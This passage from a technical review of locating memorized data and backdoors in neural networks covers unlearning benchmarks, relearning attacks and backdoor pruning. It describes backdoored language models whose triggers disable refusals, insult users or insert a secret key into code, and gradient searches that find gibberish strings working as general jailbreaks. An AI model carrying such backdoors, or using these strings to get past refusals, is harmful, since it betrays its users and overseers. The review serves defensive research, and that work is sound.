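All five methods did far better than random selection, and the learned masks did best. When the sentence was in 0.1 percent of the neurons and each method could select 0.5 percent, Hard Concrete found more than 80 percent of the neurons holding the sentence in three of the four models, whereas random selection would find about 0.5 percent. However, because each method selected five times as many neurons as held the sentence, most of its selection would be wrong even if it included all the correct neurons. At 80 percent recall, only 16 percent of the selected neurons are correct.

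Recall was lower when the sentence was spread over 1 percent of the neurons, possibly because training didn't use all the neurons it could change. All the information added in training is in the chosen neurons, but some of them may store none of it.

A second benchmark used sequences that the models had memorized during their original training. There is no answer key for these, so Chang and colleagues silenced the named neurons and measured how many tokens of the target sequence the model could still predict, and how many tokens of other memorized sequences. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 0.5 percent of the neurons lowered accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

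| Neurons chosen by | Target sequence | Other memorized sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activation | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The methods that erased most of the target also did the most damage elsewhere. Single ablation, which was run only on smaller models, lowered accuracy on the target by 46 points in GPT-2 XL, compared with 57 for Hard Concrete. It directly measures the effect of deleting each neuron, but it was a worse guide than Hard Concrete to deleting many neurons together, as one would expect if some neurons are redundant.

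The other sequences damaged tended to be related to the target. Silencing the neurons found for one mailing address also made the model forget other addresses, and something similar happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Some web pages quote several of these works together, so the model may have learned the quotations together. Either Hard Concrete picks neurons that aren't specific to a sequence, or the model stores related sequences in the same neurons. The tests with planted sentences can't distinguish these explanations, because each copy of the model contains only one planted sentence.

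Chang and colleagues also compared silencing 0.1 percent of the neurons in each of 47 layers with silencing the same total number in a single layer. Spreading the deletions erased more of the target sequence than concentrating them in any single layer except the lowest, where deletions damaged every sequence. Natural memorization therefore seems to be spread over many layers, as the planted sentences were.

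### Unlearning at the true location

A score that finds planted neurons is useful for unlearning only if changing those neurons works better than changing others. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They used TOFU, which has 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors, and took a tenth of it as the forget set.

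The first experiment compared existing scores with random selection. The activation score, MemFlex and WAGLE each ranked the MLP neurons' output vectors, and training could then change only the top 10 percent. The training used negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of the forget-set answers relative to the original model.

More forgetting usually means more damage to other knowledge, so a comparison at one stopping point can favor either side. Lee and colleagues therefore blended the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions and evaluated every blend. They summarized the results with two measures:

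- The trade-off area is based on extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model completes on its own after the shortest beginning that suffices. If it needs the first 3 of 10 tokens, the strength is 0.7. The area is larger when the model keeps more of the retained answers at each level of forgetting.
- Forget quality compares the model's behavior on the forget set with that of a model that never trained on it. They read it at the point where general performance has fallen to 95 percent of its original level. The values are negative, and closer to zero is better.

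| Vectors that could change | Llama, area | Llama, forget quality | OLMo, area | OLMo, forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | **0.529** | **−14.87** | **0.582** | **−14.13** |
| Activation | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Changing randomly chosen vectors gave the best results on every measure. However, the learning rate had to be six times as high as with vectors chosen by WAGLE or the activation score for the model to forget nearly everything. So these two scores probably found vectors to which the output is sensitive, but changing those vectors didn't give a better balance.

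MemFlex and WAGLE were not designed to rank output vectors, which could put them at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues therefore also ran WAGLE in its original form, on individual weights. Random selection again did slightly better on the area (0.536 against 0.532) and clearly better on forget quality (−11.40 against −13.54). But this version lets 80 percent of the weights change, so most of the randomly chosen weights are also in WAGLE's selection. In two further tests, one with 5 percent of the vectors and one with RMU as the unlearning method, WAGLE did very slightly better on the area but still worse on forget quality.

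These scores might have failed simply because they picked the wrong vectors. The next experiment removed that possibility:

1. Train the model on the retain set, with all weights free to change. This is the model that unlearning should recover.
2. Choose 10 percent of the output vectors at random and train the model on the forget set, changing only those vectors.
3. Unlearn the forget set twice from the same starting point, once by changing only those vectors and once by changing an equal number of randomly chosen vectors outside the set.

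Lee and colleagues repeated this with five random seeds for four unlearning methods: Weighted Gradient Ascent (WGA), NPO, RMU and DPO, which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer. Each cell gives the result at the true location, then at the random one.

| Model | Method | Trade-off area | p | Forget quality | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | WGA | 0.593 / 0.586 | 0.61 | −10.00 / −10.33 | 0.46 |
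| | NPO | 0.619 / 0.625 | 0.71 | −8.56 / −9.45 | 0.31 |
| | DPO | 0.492 / 0.497 | 0.66 | −13.60 / −13.26 | 0.68 |
| | RMU | 0.502 / 0.506 | 0.37 | −13.64 / −13.75 | 0.39 |
| OLMo | WGA | 0.605 / 0.609 | 0.64 | −13.77 / −13.88 | 0.56 |
| | NPO | 0.639 / 0.638 | 0.52 | −14.33 / −14.19 | 0.72 |
| | DPO | 0.568 / 0.561 | 0.36 | −13.52 / −13.62 | 0.57 |
| | RMU | 0.439 / 0.437 | 0.62 | −13.62 / −12.95 | 0.57 |

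Unlearning at the true location did better in 9 of the 16 comparisons, about what chance would give, and no p-value was below 0.3. With five seeds, the experiment could have missed an advantage of about a point in forget quality, since results for the same method often varied by that much. But it rules out the large benefit that localized unlearning is supposed to bring. A smaller test on invented personal records, such as phone numbers and email addresses, gave the same result (areas of 0.482 and 0.473, p = 0.44).

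All four unlearning methods use only the model's final output or one layer's hidden state, so they may not have made good use of the true location. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained the model to reproduce the step 1 model's MLP outputs in every layer. Changing the random vectors reproduced these outputs about as well as changing the true ones.

To see how an update elsewhere can do this, suppose a layer has three neurons, A, B and C, each with one outgoing weight, and training on the forget set raised A's weight by 1.

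| | Activations of A, B, C | Effect of planting on the layer's output | After lowering B's weight by 2 and raising C's by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-set question | 1, 1, 1 | +1 | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 |
| Retained question | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 − 2 + 2 = 0 |
| Rewording of the forget-set question | 1, 0.5, 1 | +1 | 1 − 1 + 1 = +1 |

Changing B and C cancels the planted information on the first two questions without touching A, so no test of the output on those questions can distinguish this from resetting A. The rewording still elicits the planted information in full, whereas resetting A would have removed it everywhere. Lee and colleagues' measures of the trade-off would not detect this difference if the test questions resembled those used for unlearning.

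### LACUNA and the oracle

LACUNA, which Boglioni and colleagues published in July 2026, plants information in individual weights and tests whether it comes back. They started with OLMo models of 1 billion and 7 billion weights and profiles of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5 percent of the weights, with no overlap, and excluded the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer layers.

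They then continued training the models on a mixture of ordinary text and text about the people. Ordinary text could change every weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. The forget set came from three groups and the retain set from the other three, so the profiles to forget and those to keep are in different weights.

To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues looked at which weights an unlearning method changed. They computed an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random weight from the forget mask shows a stronger sign of targeted change than a random weight outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. They tried several signs, including how far a weight moved and whether it moved back toward its value before the planting, and used each method's best result.

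They tested AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference. For comparison, they added an oracle that is given the forget mask and changes only the weights in it, using the simple gradient-difference method. The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1-billion-weight model. The second and third columns give the percentage of answer tokens the model still got right.

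| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Change in MMLU, points | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 | 0.915 |

The AUCs were almost the same for birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers, and in the larger model. SimNPO was effective at unlearning in the larger model too, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle lowered it by at most 1.5.

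These AUCs don't directly measure how well importance scores rank weights. SimNPO uses no importance score, so its low AUC shows only that a model can forget an answer without changes to the weights where training stored it. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose which layers or matrices to edit, but the forget mask includes nearly the same share of the weights in every matrix it covers, so choosing among those matrices can't separate masked weights from the rest. Precision was no higher when Boglioni and colleagues measured it within only the parts that these two methods edited.

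### Relearning as a test

To test whether the forgotten data could be recovered, Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models to answer questions about people in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then asked for the data in each of the 100 forgotten profiles 200 times and counted how many profiles leaked at least once.

For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex left a large part of the forget set recoverable. SimNPO left less, and the oracle left the least. But for phone and driver's license numbers, SimNPO did as well as the oracle, despite its near-chance precision. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model, an exception Boglioni and colleagues don't explain. SimNPO and the oracle also tended to leak the same profiles, so some information may be hard to remove whichever weights a method changes.

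Finding no leak is weaker evidence than finding one. The larger model leaked much less than the smaller one, but Boglioni and colleagues can't tell whether unlearning worked better in the larger model or their relearning procedure was too weak to recover the data. A more thorough attack might change the ranking of the methods.

The oracle's advantage could also come from its unlearning objective, which differs from that of the other three methods, or from being able to change only 15 percent of the masked part of the network. Isolating the effect of the location would require running gradient difference on a random mask of the same size and repeating the relearning test. Without that comparison, LACUNA shows that accurate localization can accompany resistance to relearning, but not that it causes the resistance.

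### Storage and the better intervention

In September 2026, Qian and colleagues separated the question of where a fact is stored from that of where it is best to intervene. They stored invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B using either the model's original weights or LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves those weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices whose product the model adds to them.

The researchers then used a storage score to identify where each fact was stored. It reached an AUROC of 0.981 (the same measure as the AUC in LACUNA) and was right for 17 of 18 pairs of facts. Next, they used NPO to unlearn 36 facts in each of the two places, with the same batches, number of steps and number of adjustable weights. Unlearning a fact where it was stored gave the better result for only 17 of the 36.

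The outcomes were far from random, because LoRA gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts. If half of the facts were stored in each place, as the pairs suggest, LoRA did better for all 18 facts stored in the original weights and for 17 of the 18 stored in LoRA. The result depended heavily on the kind of update and hardly at all on where the fact was stored.

The experiment therefore shows that even a score that identifies storage very well can be a poor guide to where to intervene. But it compares two kinds of parameters, one of which seems to suit NPO better, so it doesn't show that location would be irrelevant in a choice between two sets of ordinary weights, which is the choice most importance scores are used to make.

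### Scoring the effect of an update

As an alternative to localization, Qian and colleagues propose the Intervention Score, which predicts what the unlearning step itself would do. It ranks groups of weights, in their main experiments the output vectors of MLP neurons. Write u for the direction of the first unlearning step, so that a step of size η changes the weights by −ηu. If g_q is the gradient of a test loss q, then restricting the step to one group changes that loss by approximately η times

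e_q = −g_q·u

where the product includes only the weights in the group. They compute this for four sets of examples: the forget set (F), the retain set (R), other behavior to protect (P) and neutral material (N). Each test loss has its sign arranged so that a positive e_F means useful forgetting, while a positive e_R or e_P means damage. The score is

(e_F − max(e_R, e_P, 0)) / (|e_N| + ε)

with a small constant ε to avoid division by zero. Suppose the predicted effects for one vector are 6 on the forget set, 4 on the retain set, 1 on protected behavior and 1 on neutral material. Its score is (6 − 4)/1 = 2. Another vector with effects of 3, 0.5, −1 and 0.5 scores (3 − 0.5)/0.5 = 5, so it ranks higher although it contributes less forgetting. Like SNIP, the score multiplies a slope by a movement, but it uses the movement that unlearning would actually make instead of a deletion.

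The ranking therefore changes with the unlearning method. On facts derived from TOFU, the sets of vectors selected for NPO and SimNPO shared only about a quarter of their members. On LACUNA, an existing selection method based on causal effects ranked first of ten under NPO but eighth under SimNPO.

Random selection did surprisingly well on the TOFU facts. Qian and colleagues measured success as forgetting minus damage. Their method, which combines their score with a check late in training that can replace some of the selected vectors, beat random selection by only 0.005 under NPO and 0.007 under SimNPO. It beat WAGLE by 0.136 and 0.298. Random selection beat seven of the nine other methods, including MemFlex, WAGLE and a storage score, which supports the finding of Lee and colleagues.

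On LACUNA the picture was different:

| Vectors chosen by | Success under NPO | Success under SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.11 | 1.04 |
| Storage score | 5.84 | 1.49 |
| WAGLE | 6.25 | 1.47 |
| MemFlex | 6.37 | 1.75 |

Here the scores did help, but probably not by finding the storage location. LACUNA's forget mask is a random 15 percent of individual weights, so an output vector of 4,096 weights contains about 614 of them, rarely more than 50 above or below that. Nearly all the vectors therefore hold about the same share of the planted data. The better vectors must differ in something else, such as how strongly they affect the answers or how much damage changing them does.

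Without the late check, the Intervention Score averaged 4.19 across the two unlearning methods on LACUNA, compared with 3.07 for random selection and 4.06 for MemFlex, a lead over MemFlex that is within the margin of error. With gradient difference as the unlearning method, several older selection methods did better, mainly because of the results on birth cities, and new random seeds reversed the order of two nearly tied methods. The late check improved six of twelve runs in that test and left the other six unchanged, with a median gain close to zero. The score's first-order prediction of an update's effect doesn't reliably pick the best weights, although predicting that effect is a sensible goal.

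### Why the results differ

The three unlearning studies don't contradict one another as much as their conclusions suggest, because they compared different things.

| Test | Where the information was planted | Compared with an equal number of other weights, using the same method | Relearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Output vectors of neurons | Yes, chosen at random | No |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Scattered single weights | No | Yes |
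| Qian and colleagues, planted facts | Original weights or LoRA | Yes, but of a different kind | No |

The lack of an advantage in the first test and the oracle's resistance in the second could both be real. As the layer with three neurons shows, weights elsewhere can cancel planted information on the questions used for unlearning. The trade-off between forgetting and retention then looks equally good at either location. But the cancellation depends on B and C keeping their new weights and on their activations staying in the same proportion to A's. Further training can change both, and then the information in A affects the output again, whereas resetting A would have removed that information from it.

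Evidence from reworded questions fits this account. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined unlearned models that matched a retrained model on the wordings used for unlearning. On new wordings, they still showed knowledge that a model never trained on the facts would lack. Of the models produced by unlearning methods that use a loss on the model's answers, 77 to 87 percent failed the test with new wordings. Methods that altered the weights more directly generalized better across wordings but damaged knowledge that the model was supposed to keep.

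The two setups also differ in what else the true location contains. In LACUNA, the profiles to keep have their own masks, so the oracle can't change the weights assigned to them. Lee and colleagues trained all the weights on the retain set before planting the forget set, so their true location also carries knowledge to keep, and updating it isn't automatically safer than updating other vectors. Knowing the location may improve the trade-off between forgetting and damage only when the knowledge to forget is stored separately from the knowledge to keep. In that case, a developer also has the least need for an update rule that balances the two.

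If a random mask for LACUNA were drawn from the whole masked part of the network outside the forget mask, about 18 percent of its weights would belong to the retained profiles, and the comparison would favor the oracle. A fairer control would draw only from weights assigned to neither the forget set nor the retain set. If the oracle still leaked less than this control, the difference would be due to the location itself.

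Some evidence also suggests that resistance to relearning doesn't require a precise location. In Guo and colleagues' experiments on athletes' sports, updating all weights resisted relearning about as well as updating only the lookup layers. Similarly, SimNPO did as well as the oracle on numerical data in LACUNA.

### Whether planted storage resembles natural storage

All of these experiments add information to a model that has already learned a language, and they keep most weights from changing. In ordinary training, every weight can change on every example, and a fact can end up stored in several copies. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their finding may not hold for models trained this way. They planted the forget set in 10 percent of the vectors because the model then learned about as well as when all its weights could change.

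LACUNA is closer to ordinary training, since the profiles are mixed with 4.3 billion tokens of general text that can update the whole network. But the mixture contains about 3.4 billion tokens of profile text and related questions for only 1,200 people, while a real person's phone number may occur only a few times in a training set. Even with this much repetition, the models memorized fewer profiles than without masks. When each group had only 1 or 2 percent of the weights, they memorized too few to be useful.

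The scattered masks are artificial too. In preliminary tests, Boglioni and colleagues also used masks made of whole attention heads and MLP neurons, and the models memorized about as much. This suggests that training can store such data almost anywhere it is allowed to, but it doesn't show where training would store the data if it could change every parameter. If training without a mask favors certain layers or neurons, a method that looks for those could do better on data stored without a mask than it did on LACUNA.

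A planted test can also mismeasure a score's accuracy. If the score ranks older weights highly because the model needs them to write digits, the benchmark will count those weights as errors even though they affect the answer. It will also count every weight in the mask as correct, though some may have changed without affecting the answer.

Chang and colleagues provide the best evidence that results from planted tests carry over to natural sentences. The five methods rank in the same order on their two benchmarks, so a method that is good at finding planted sentences tends to be good at finding neurons that matter for natural ones. This agreement concerns deletion, though, and is not evidence about where to apply an unlearning update.

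Unlearning at the true location gave no advantage, and this probably carries over to natural storage, at least for the trade-off between forgetting and retention. In an ordinary model, a developer has no complete list of storage weights and may have more copies of a fact to deal with. Localization could still do better on natural data if training separates the facts to forget from those to keep more cleanly than a random choice of vectors does. The near-chance precision of AlphaEdit and MemFlex on LACUNA carries over less well, because those methods look for layers and matrices, and the masks were scattered so that none would stand out.

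## Backdoor removal by pruning

Most of the unlearning methods described so far use examples of what they should remove. A defender who downloads a model that may contain a backdoor usually has no such examples, because only the attacker knows the trigger. The defender typically has a small set of clean data (ordinary inputs with correct labels), which can serve as a retain set but not as a forget set.

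On clean data, a neuron that responds only to the trigger can look exactly like one that does nothing, as can a fully dormant backup. A score computed on clean data therefore needs an extra assumption about how backdoor neurons differ from the rest. The Shapley-value defense of Guan and colleagues avoided this need by using images that contained the trigger.

Researchers developed most of these scores for image classifiers, where they usually prune filters (channels). Many of the papers call these units neurons.

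### Neurons that clean inputs leave inactive

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, assume that a backdoor occupies spare capacity, meaning neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and respond when the trigger is present. They found such neurons in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored face recognizer. Their pruning method takes three steps:

1. Run the network on clean data and record the average activation of every neuron in that layer.
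2. Delete the neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and measure clean accuracy after each deletion.
3. Stop when clean accuracy has dropped by more than 4 percent.

This is ordinary pruning with a different purpose. The score doesn't have to distinguish backdoor neurons from useless ones, because the method deletes both. In 2018, pruning alone gave these attack success rates, in percent:

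| Network | Trigger | Effect of the trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognizer | A particular pair of sunglasses | Identifies the wearer as a chosen person | 99 | 0 |
| Spoken-digit recognizer | A noise pattern | Gives the next digit up | 77 | 13 |
| Traffic-sign recognizer | A sticky note | Gives the wrong type of sign | 98 | 35 |

The attack success rate fell sharply only after pruning had removed 68 to 82 percent of the layer's neurons. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't see when this happens, so they have to use clean accuracy to decide when to stop. Any backdoor neurons that are more active on clean data than the last neuron deleted stay in the network. The full Fine-Pruning method therefore also fine-tunes the pruned network briefly on clean data.

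### Small changes that activate a dormant neuron

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) also assumes that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean inputs, but adds that a small change to their weights can activate them. A similar change to useless neurons should not affect the output in this way.

Wu and Wang multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ. They then searched, within a fixed limit, for the δ and ξ that made the network perform worst on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one under the same limit. They assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's chosen class, even though no image contained the trigger.

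Suppose a neuron's weighted sum on a clean image is 5 and its bias is −5.2. The total is −0.2, which the nonlinear function sets to zero, so both the activation and the gradient are zero. If the weights grow by 10 percent and the bias shrinks by 10 percent, the total is 5.5 − 4.68 = 0.82 and the neuron becomes active. The search starts from random changes, so it can find changes like these even though the gradient at the original weights is zero.

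To choose neurons, the method learns a mask m with one value between 0 and 1 per neuron, by minimizing

α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

where L is the loss on clean data, w and b are the weights and biases, and the maximum is over the allowed changes δ and ξ. The first term keeps clean accuracy high. The second lowers the mask of neurons through which a small change can do a lot of harm. The method then deletes every neuron whose mask falls below a threshold.

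The next table gives attack success rates in percent for an image classifier when the defender has 500 clean images. The fine-tuning column uses the higher of the two learning rates that Wu and Wang tried.

| Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100.0 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Blended pattern | 100.0 | 10.2 | 65.4 | 0.5 |
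| Trigger varies by image, one target class | 98.5 | 1.7 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| Trigger varies by image, several target classes | 92.9 | 1.8 | 32.4 | 0.9 |
| Poisoned images keep their correct labels | 99.9 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Wave pattern | 94.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average loss of clean accuracy, points | | 7.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Sensitivity was a much better guide to what to prune than low activation for three of the six attacks. But fine-tuning lowered the average attack success rate to 3 percent without any importance score. The main benefit of the score here is that pruning with it removes the backdoor with less loss of accuracy.

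### Unlearning and recovering the clean task

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, start from the assumption that the clean task and the backdoor are largely independent, so that damaging one leaves most of the other intact. They allow for some overlap between the weights behind the two. Their method works as follows:

1. Raise the loss on a few hundred clean images until the network does little better than guessing. All the weights can change.
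2. Freeze the damaged weights and give every filter a mask that starts at 1 and can only move between 0 and 1. Adjust the masks to lower the loss on the same images.
3. Return to the original network and delete the filters whose masks have dropped close to zero.

The second step can only scale whole filters down, so it has to work with the weights the first step damaged. If it could change every weight, it might undo the damage. Li and colleagues explain that the network reuses backdoor neurons during this step to make up for the lost clean features, which lowers those neurons' masks. A simpler explanation may be enough, because they also found that the damaged network tends to put clean images in the attacker's target class, and scaling down the filters that favor this class is an easy way to lower the loss.

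Deleting 41 neurons from one backdoored network lowered the attack success rate from 100 to 0.2 percent with no significant loss of clean accuracy. The method did better than the older Adversarial Neuron Pruning against 9 of 12 attacks on one dataset and all 5 on another. Adversarial Neuron Pruning failed against some attacks in which the attacker controls the training procedure or edits the weights directly. Li and colleagues suggest that in these cases the backdoor is too closely entangled with ordinary features for small changes to reveal it.

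### Weights larger than the clean task explains

A fourth approach uses weight magnitude. Many networks are trained with weight decay, which shrinks weights that do little to lower the loss. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) therefore assumes that the magnitude of a filter's weights reflects its total contribution to the clean task and the backdoor. If a filter has large weights but hardly affects clean accuracy, it is suspected of serving the backdoor.

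The basic version learns one mask value per filter by minimizing the clean loss plus λ times the sum of each filter's norm multiplied by its mask. Suppose λ is 0.01. A filter with a norm of 4 adds 0.04 to the penalty, so the method deletes it if that raises the clean loss by only 0.01. A filter with a norm of 1 adds 0.01, so the method keeps it if deleting it would raise the clean loss by 0.05.

The penalty on filter norms fails if a backdoor filter is small. A norm of 0.1 adds only 0.001 to the penalty, so even a slight contribution to the clean task protects the filter. Li and colleagues found that the penalty alone did not fully remove some of the more advanced backdoors, whose filters had small weights and were hard to tell from useless ones. They therefore added a step that first unlearns the clean task, as in Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, and another that protects filters important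 to clean accuracy.

They also measured how much deleting each filter raised the loss on clean images and on images with the trigger. For many filters, deletion raised both losses. Li and colleagues assume that separate weights inside each of these hybrid filters serve the two tasks. If so, deleting single weights could be more precise than deleting the whole filter.

### Backdoors in ordinary neurons

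An attacker who controls training can deliberately make a backdoor share neurons with ordinary behavior, and Liu and colleagues found that such a backdoor can evade pruning. This sharing can also arise without any effort by the attacker.

In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) tested pruning on a network with five layers of 512 neurons that classifies internet traffic as harmless or as an attack. The backdoor's trigger was a slight variation in one field of the packet headers, which made the network accept attack traffic as harmless. They tried pruning the least active neurons in all layers, in only the first layer, and in only the last layer. None of these attempts removed the backdoor at all, and heavy pruning lowered ordinary accuracy. Choosing neurons by how often they were active, instead of how strongly, didn't help either.

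Bachl and colleagues then computed the correlation between each neuron's activation and the presence of the trigger. If some neurons served only the backdoor and the rest only the ordinary task, the correlations should be close to 1 or 0. Many were in between, and the neurons pruned first did not have the highest correlations. They conclude that most neurons served both purposes. A correlation doesn't prove that a neuron helps cause the wrong answer, but this explanation fits the failure of pruning.

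The same idea worked much better on a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Each tree sorts an input through yes-or-no questions until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, which gives the tree's prediction. Bachl and colleagues deleted the leaves that clean traffic used least. On one dataset this removed the backdoor, and accuracy stayed above 99 percent with 90 percent of the leaves gone. On the other, the backdoor still worked about 30 percent of the time, because some ordinary traffic also had the variation used as the trigger. Pruning by use therefore works when the backdoor uses separate parts of the model, which is common in a tree but not guaranteed in a neural network.

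In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure in spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses instead of continuous values. The trigger was a change in the timing of the input. They ranked the neurons in the last hidden layer by how often each fired on 2,000 clean samples, then deleted the least active until clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points. Across three datasets and two network designs, the attack success rate did not change in three of the six cases. It fell by 12, 25 and 28 points in the others, with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27 points.

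Riaño and colleagues attribute this failure to a backdoor inside neurons that also do normal work, but they inferred this without testing the neurons separately. They left out the fine-tuning stage of Fine-Pruning, which they expect would restore accuracy but not remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning did remove most of each backdoor in Wu and Wang's image classifier, but in the traffic classifier it hardly weakened the backdoor and took more computation than training a new network.

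### Are backdoors more localized than general ability?

Language models learn general abilities from vast amounts of varied text, while an attacker can plant a backdoor with a short round of fine-tuning. The backdoor might therefore occupy fewer parts of the model than those abilities do, so that pruning would destroy it first. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *ToxScreen* on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights.

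Pruning removed 10, 50 or 90 percent of the attention heads, MLP layers or individual weights. The individual weights removed were either the smallest in the whole network, the smallest in each layer, or a random selection. Accuracy on MMLU served as the measure of general ability.

The hypothesis held for backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Deleting half of the heads lowered the average attack success rate from about 21 to 10 percent, and deleting half of the MLP layers lowered it to 7 percent. In both cases, MMLU accuracy fell to between 43 and 45 percent, about three quarters of its original value. Deleting half of the individual weights lowered the attack success rate to about 2 percent, but MMLU accuracy fell to about 30 percent, not far above guessing.

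The models lost roughly 40 percent of their ability, measured from the 25 percent that guessing would score, while attack success fell by one half to two thirds. The difference between the two losses is therefore smaller than the raw scores suggest. An attack also counts as successful only if the model's answer carries out the harmful request, and a damaged model may fail to write such an answer even if the trigger still stops it from refusing.

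The hypothesis failed for backdoors that make a model's answers strongly negative in tone. Deleting half of the heads or MLP layers lowered the attack success rate from 46 to about 26 percent, and MMLU accuracy from 58 to about 44 percent. The two losses are almost equal as proportions if MMLU accuracy is measured from chance. Deleting 90 percent reduced MMLU accuracy to chance but raised the attack success rate to between 61 and 81 percent. Hughes and colleagues take this to mean that the backdoor persists and can grow stronger as the model degrades. The language model used to score tone may instead have classified broken text as negative. Testing the same pruned models without the trigger would help distinguish these explanations.

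Hughes and colleagues included random deletion, but they report only one result for all the methods that delete individual weights, so we can't tell whether choosing weights by magnitude removed more of the backdoor than choosing them at random. The experiment compares how robust two behaviors are to damage, and it provides little evidence about whether a score can locate a backdoor.

### Searching for a substitute trigger

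A defender who can find an input that triggers the backdoor does not have to rely on clean data alone. DeCNIP, described in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), takes this approach against backdoors that make a language model answer harmful requests.

The method first searches for a three-token string that, when placed before a harmful request, makes the model's output resemble its output on harmless requests. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap. The strings it finds are mostly gibberish unrelated to the real trigger, but they elicit harmful answers about as often as the real trigger does.

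It then averages each MLP neuron's activation over harmful requests with these strings, and compares that average with the neuron's average over harmless requests and harmful ones without the strings. A neuron counts as critical if its activation rises by more than a fixed amount and a fixed proportion. In some weight matrices, a neuron also counts if its activation changes sign and the change is large enough. The method multiplies the weights of critical neurons by a small factor, for which the paper gives both 0.01 and 0.1. The cutoffs differ between models, and on average about 0.1 percent of neurons are critical.

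Across five models and four attacks, this lowered the average attack success rate from 65 percent to 2.9 percent with the substitute strings and 2.5 percent with the real triggers. The models kept about 97 percent of their performance on ordinary tasks. Safety fine-tuning, the best of seven other defenses, left an average attack success rate of 23 percent. None of the seven weakens an equal number of random neurons, so the comparison doesn't show how much choosing neurons by their score helps.

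Li and colleagues assume that the defender does not know the trigger. But in their experiments, the method accepted a substitute string only if it worked at least 90 percent as often as the real trigger. Setting this threshold requires the real trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess the threshold, and the results don't show how well that would work.

In ToxScreen, gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger and instead found strings that work as general jailbreaks. DeCNIP's substitute triggers may also be general jailbreaks. Even so, weakening the neurons that these substitutes activate also disabled the real triggers, so at least some of those neurons were necessary for the backdoor.

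### Removing a direction when the trigger is known

NEEDLE, from *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026), requires the most knowledge from the defender, who must know the trigger and how the attacker inserts it into a prompt. The defender can then produce as many triggered examples as needed. NEEDLE removes a direction instead of neurons because a direction can span many neurons that also contribute to other behaviors.

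At each layer, the method averages the hidden states over the model's answers separately with and without the trigger. It takes the difference between the two averages, removes the part that lies along the no-trigger average, and scales the result to length 1 to get the backdoor direction b. It also finds four directions that distinguish refusals from compliant answers to harmful requests, and uses them as the columns of a matrix R.

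Deleting b alone would be risky because it overlaps with the refusal directions. NEEDLE first takes the part of b that is perpendicular to all four:

u = b − RRᵀb

It then changes each matrix W through which attention or the MLP writes to the hidden state, in layers 12 to 34:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

After this edit, bᵀW′ is zero, so the matrix writes nothing along the backdoor direction. RᵀW′ equals RᵀW, so its output along the refusal directions is unchanged for a given input. Edits in earlier layers still change the inputs to later layers, so a small update to each MLP corrects the resulting drift in refusal.

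Suppose there is a single refusal direction, (1, 0), and b is (0.6, 0.8). If a matrix originally wrote the vector (1, 1), projecting out b would leave (0.16, −0.12), reducing the refusal signal from 1 to 0.16. NEEDLE instead leaves (1, −0.75), which keeps the refusal signal at 1 and has a dot product of zero with b. The rest of the hidden state changes more when b overlaps more with the refusal direction. If b were (0.96, 0.28), the result would be (1, −3.43).

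Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B with three backdoors, which make the model insult the user, refuse ordinary requests, or insert a secret key into code. NEEDLE lowered the average attack success rate from 99.5 to 1.7 percent in Gemma and from 99.1 to 5.0 percent in Qwen. General ability fell by less than 1 percent on average.

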